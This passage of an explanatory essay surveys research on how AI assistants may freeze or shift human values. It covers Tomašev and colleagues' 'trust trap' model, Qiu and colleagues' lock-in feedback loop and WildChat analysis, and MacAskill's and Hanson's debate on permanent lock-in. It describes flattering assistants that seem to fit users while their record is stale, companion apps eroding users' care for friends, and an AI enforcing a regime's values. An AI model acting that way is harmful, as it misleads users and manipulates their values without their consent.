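| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Users cannot judge how far behind they are by how well their assistant seems to know them. The gap between the user and the assistant's record is v / λ, which does not depend on α. With λ = 0.1, this gap is 0.02 whether the user's lag is 0.08 or 0.24. In the model, people's reliance on their assistant depends only on this gap, and with the standard settings they would rely on it more than 99% of the time in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap worse, because a flattering assistant seems to fit the user even when its record is out of date.

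The lag grows if people also learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what users take for current conditions comes from the assistant's record of them, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. A lagging public can also slow its institutions. If laws and customs follow public opinion as fast as people learn from experience, conditions would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, and at a third of that speed with the assistants' pull.

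A fixed constitution pulls every user towards it, so it can also make separate communities more alike. Suppose two communities have no contact, one is best served by values at +1 and the other by values at −1, and the constitution is at 0. If the assistants learn from the constitution as fast as from their users, and the other settings stay as before, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as the values that would serve them best.

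### Sudden change

The researchers also simulated shocks, such as a new technology that makes old norms obsolete. They moved the best-suited values by 0.8 units and counted the steps until people were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull was stronger, and longest when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating speed was below 0.1.

In a more extreme run, the best-suited values jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. People whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe this second group as trapped, but they also prove that people in their basic model always recover in the end. According to the model's equations, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 90 steps with a pull of 0.5, every 30 steps with a pull of 0.1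 and every 14 steps with no pull. The run stopped 120 steps after the shock, too soon for the group with a pull of 0.5 to recover. A step has no fixed length in real time, so the model can't show whether the delay would last months or generations.

### Is keeping up always good?

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" and conclude that any fixed amount of it makes people worse off when conditions are changing. A footnote explains that the term can also be read as a type of AI influence, and in the model the assistant carries out tasks equally well whatever α is. The assistant's pull on people's opinions therefore does harm and brings no benefit, so the best amount must be zero. This result is a reason to worry about assistants that talk people back into their old opinions, but not a reason to prefer an assistant that knows less about what its user wants.

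It is also uncertain whether real assistants pull people towards their past selves. The shared shift towards success and status in Rahman and colleagues' experiment looks more like an effect of values built into the models.

The most questionable premise is that people should adapt to their conditions. Suppose a government starts to reward citizens who inform on their neighbours. The values that "best suit current conditions" now include a willingness to inform, and someone who lags behind is holding on to a decent standard. The same lag of 0.08 now protects that standard. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the erosion of human rights as an example.

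The proposed remedy, an adaptive assistant, has the same problem. It would give less support to a user's existing values whenever they were out of step with current conditions. This would help a widower adjust to living alone, but it would also withdraw support from a dissident's convictions just when they were most unpopular. To work, the assistant would need to know which values suit the times, and whoever supplied that information would have great power over its users.

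### When people hear their own opinions back

In the basic model, each assistant learns from one person, but companies train language models on data from many people and then offer them to everyone. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop can lock a population into false or harmful beliefs.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. Each person tells an AI what they believe, and the AI combines the answers and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own answers, so they count their own opinions twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence in the next round.

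Whether this spirals out of control depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Below the threshold, the group is certain to find the right belief. Above it, confidence from the feedback loop grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people observe later. Both kinds of trust would have to exceed about 0.32 to cross the threshold in a group of ten people, but only 0.1 in a group of 100.

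On this account, an AI shared by many people is dangerous even if nobody trusts it much. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually falls as groups grow. If an AI with 100 users gave each user a hundredth of the weight, the number of users would cancel out of the formula, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The mathematical model also assumes a correct answer, which moral questions may not have. Double counting could still happen with values, because a person who hears her own view back from a trusted source may become surer of it without learning anything.

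The researchers then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who saw all their opinions and summarised them. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people started with varied views and ended up close together near one extreme, and this result held in repeated runs. However, the same model played everyone, so the model's biases may have caused some of the agreement. Comparing these runs with others in which the expert never saw the group's opinions would help separate the effect of the loop from the effect of those biases.

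For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year through a free website. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The data allowed them to test three dates when the site switched to a newer version, and the trend turned downwards at all three. They also analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for other differences. All six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

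Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain what caused the drops. A new version may have attracted different uses, and the analysis assumes that each version had learned from messages much like these. The topics people type about are also a poor measure of their values. A student who asks ten questions about abortion law for an essay adds little variety to the data, whatever she thinks about abortion.

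Countries' values grew further apart in the decades before chatbots became common. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries diverged on 27 of 40 values, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The spread between countries in how justifiable people considered homosexuality rose by 141%. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Neighbouring countries grew more alike, however, and the global divergence levelled off in the later surveys. If chatbots make values more alike, as Qiu and colleagues fear, future surveys should show countries with heavy AI use becoming more similar, even when they are geographically distant.

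### Could lock-in last?

A society may recover from decades of slow moral change if people can still argue with it, but some philosophers worry about permanent lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill disputes the common view that the effects of present actions fade over time, as they have throughout history. He uses the image of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

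MacAskill argues that values have kept changing because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face rivals and inventions they did not foresee. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and reload the original to check whether its successors still interpreted the constitution the same way. People and digital copies of them might live indefinitely. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could design them to approve of the regime. Once every important invention existed, no new technology would destabilize the regime.

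Nobody would need all of these powers at the start. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to develop the means to last another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His personal estimate is that uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

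The economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of the argument in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change, and so do the values built into software. Immortality alone would therefore not keep values stable, and a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Lasting lock-in requires one power to keep its values steady and impose them everywhere, and Hanson doubts that any AI will gain such a lead. The 2025 essay partly answers him, since reloading an original copy could undo gradual change in a way no city or firm has been able to. It also argues that separate powers could each last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Both answers rely on technology that does not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, who made a similar case for lock-in, calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy"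 in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

Hanson also argues that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He accepted that this would require locking in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to avoid a more thorough lock-in later. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to hold off competition for that long could also freeze values permanently. This risk is serious with a world government, but smaller with protections that many countries maintain separately.

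### Progress or drift?

Holding values still is a mistake only if they would otherwise have improved. Many people think the decline of slavery and the spread of women's rights show that moral views improve over time. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers the sceptical reply that people who share the views of their own time will always judge earlier views to be worse, just as an ancient Spartan would have judged ours to be worse.

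The philosopher proposes a test. If values drift at random, societies should move away from any given value as easily as towards it. If societies are slowly finding moral truths, they should arrive at some values from many starting points and find those values hard to abandon. A proper test would need records of many cultures over centuries.

Some evidence already counts against purely random drift. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in opinion on 33 moral issues across 94 societies, using surveys that go back to the 1980s. It found that the arguments for each side predict which way opinion moves. On gay marriage, for example, supporters mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. Nearly everyone gives some weight to fairness and liberty, but many people give none to purity or authority,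 so supporters win more converts. The effect was stronger in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

This may also explain part of the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found, because societies moving in the same direction at different speeds will grow apart for a time. It does not explain why Pakistan moved in the opposite direction on obedience.

A shared direction still doesn't prove that values are improving. Strimling and colleagues base their explanation on which arguments persuade people, and it would work equally well if those arguments were mistaken. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, fears that they often are. A farmer can try a new tool on one field and drop it if it fails, but a new moral norm usually has to spread through a whole community before anyone learns what it does. Hanson argues that values have changed too fast in recent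 centuries for this kind of testing, so the harm may take a long time to appear. However, he judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, which a cruel society can also do.

Even if Hanson is right that recent moral change was drift, developers would have little reason to freeze the values of 2026, which are a product of that drift. Each commitment they fix needs its own justification, as bans on slavery and torture do. Commitments that let people discover and correct mistakes, such as free speech and fair elections, are especially good candidates for entrenchment because they keep other values open to revision. MacAskill mentions the founders of the United States, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over 200 years. The same constitution originally protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment only after a civil war. Its history supports entrenching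 a few principles along with a workable way to change the rest.

The view that values are always changing can also serve as an excuse. A company whose companion app makes people care less about their friends could say that attitudes to friendship have always changed and that no influence is neutral. Both claims are true, but they don't justify the company's influence. Parents and advertisers also shape what people value, but they compete with one another, and each reaches only some of the population. A company that shapes millions of people in the same direction, and earns money from the result, needs a stronger justification than they do.

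### Which mistake is easier to notice and undo

| | Holding values still | Letting AI move them |
|---|---|---|
| What users report | Satisfaction, because the assistant fits who they were | Satisfaction, once their values have moved |
| What researchers could look for | Values changing more slowly among users than among similar non-users | Users of different models moving apart, or trends bending when a new version appears |
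| How to undo it early on | Update the assistants faster or reduce their influence | Stop the influence and give people access to the views they left behind |
| What could make it permanent | An AI that enforces present values and has no rivals | A generation that never knew the old values |

Stagnation is probably harder to notice, because it consists of a change that did not happen. When a society fails to reconsider how it treats animals, for example, there is no event to investigate. Mild stagnation is also easier to undo. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people catch up once the pull weakens, because they are still learning from experience, though this does not make up for what people suffered during the delay.

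When an AI changes people's values, there is at least a change to find, even if its cause is hard to prove. Reversing the change is harder. People who have come to care less about privacy have no reason of their own to start caring again, so ending the AI's influence won't restore their earlier values. If developers then train the next model on fresh data, they will combine both mistakes by locking in a value that AI created.

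Researchers can detect either problem only by comparing people who use these models with people who do not, or who use very different ones. Such comparisons will become harder as AI use spreads. The surveys that Jackson and Medvedev analysed ended in 2022, so they are among the last large records of human values from before chatbots were common.
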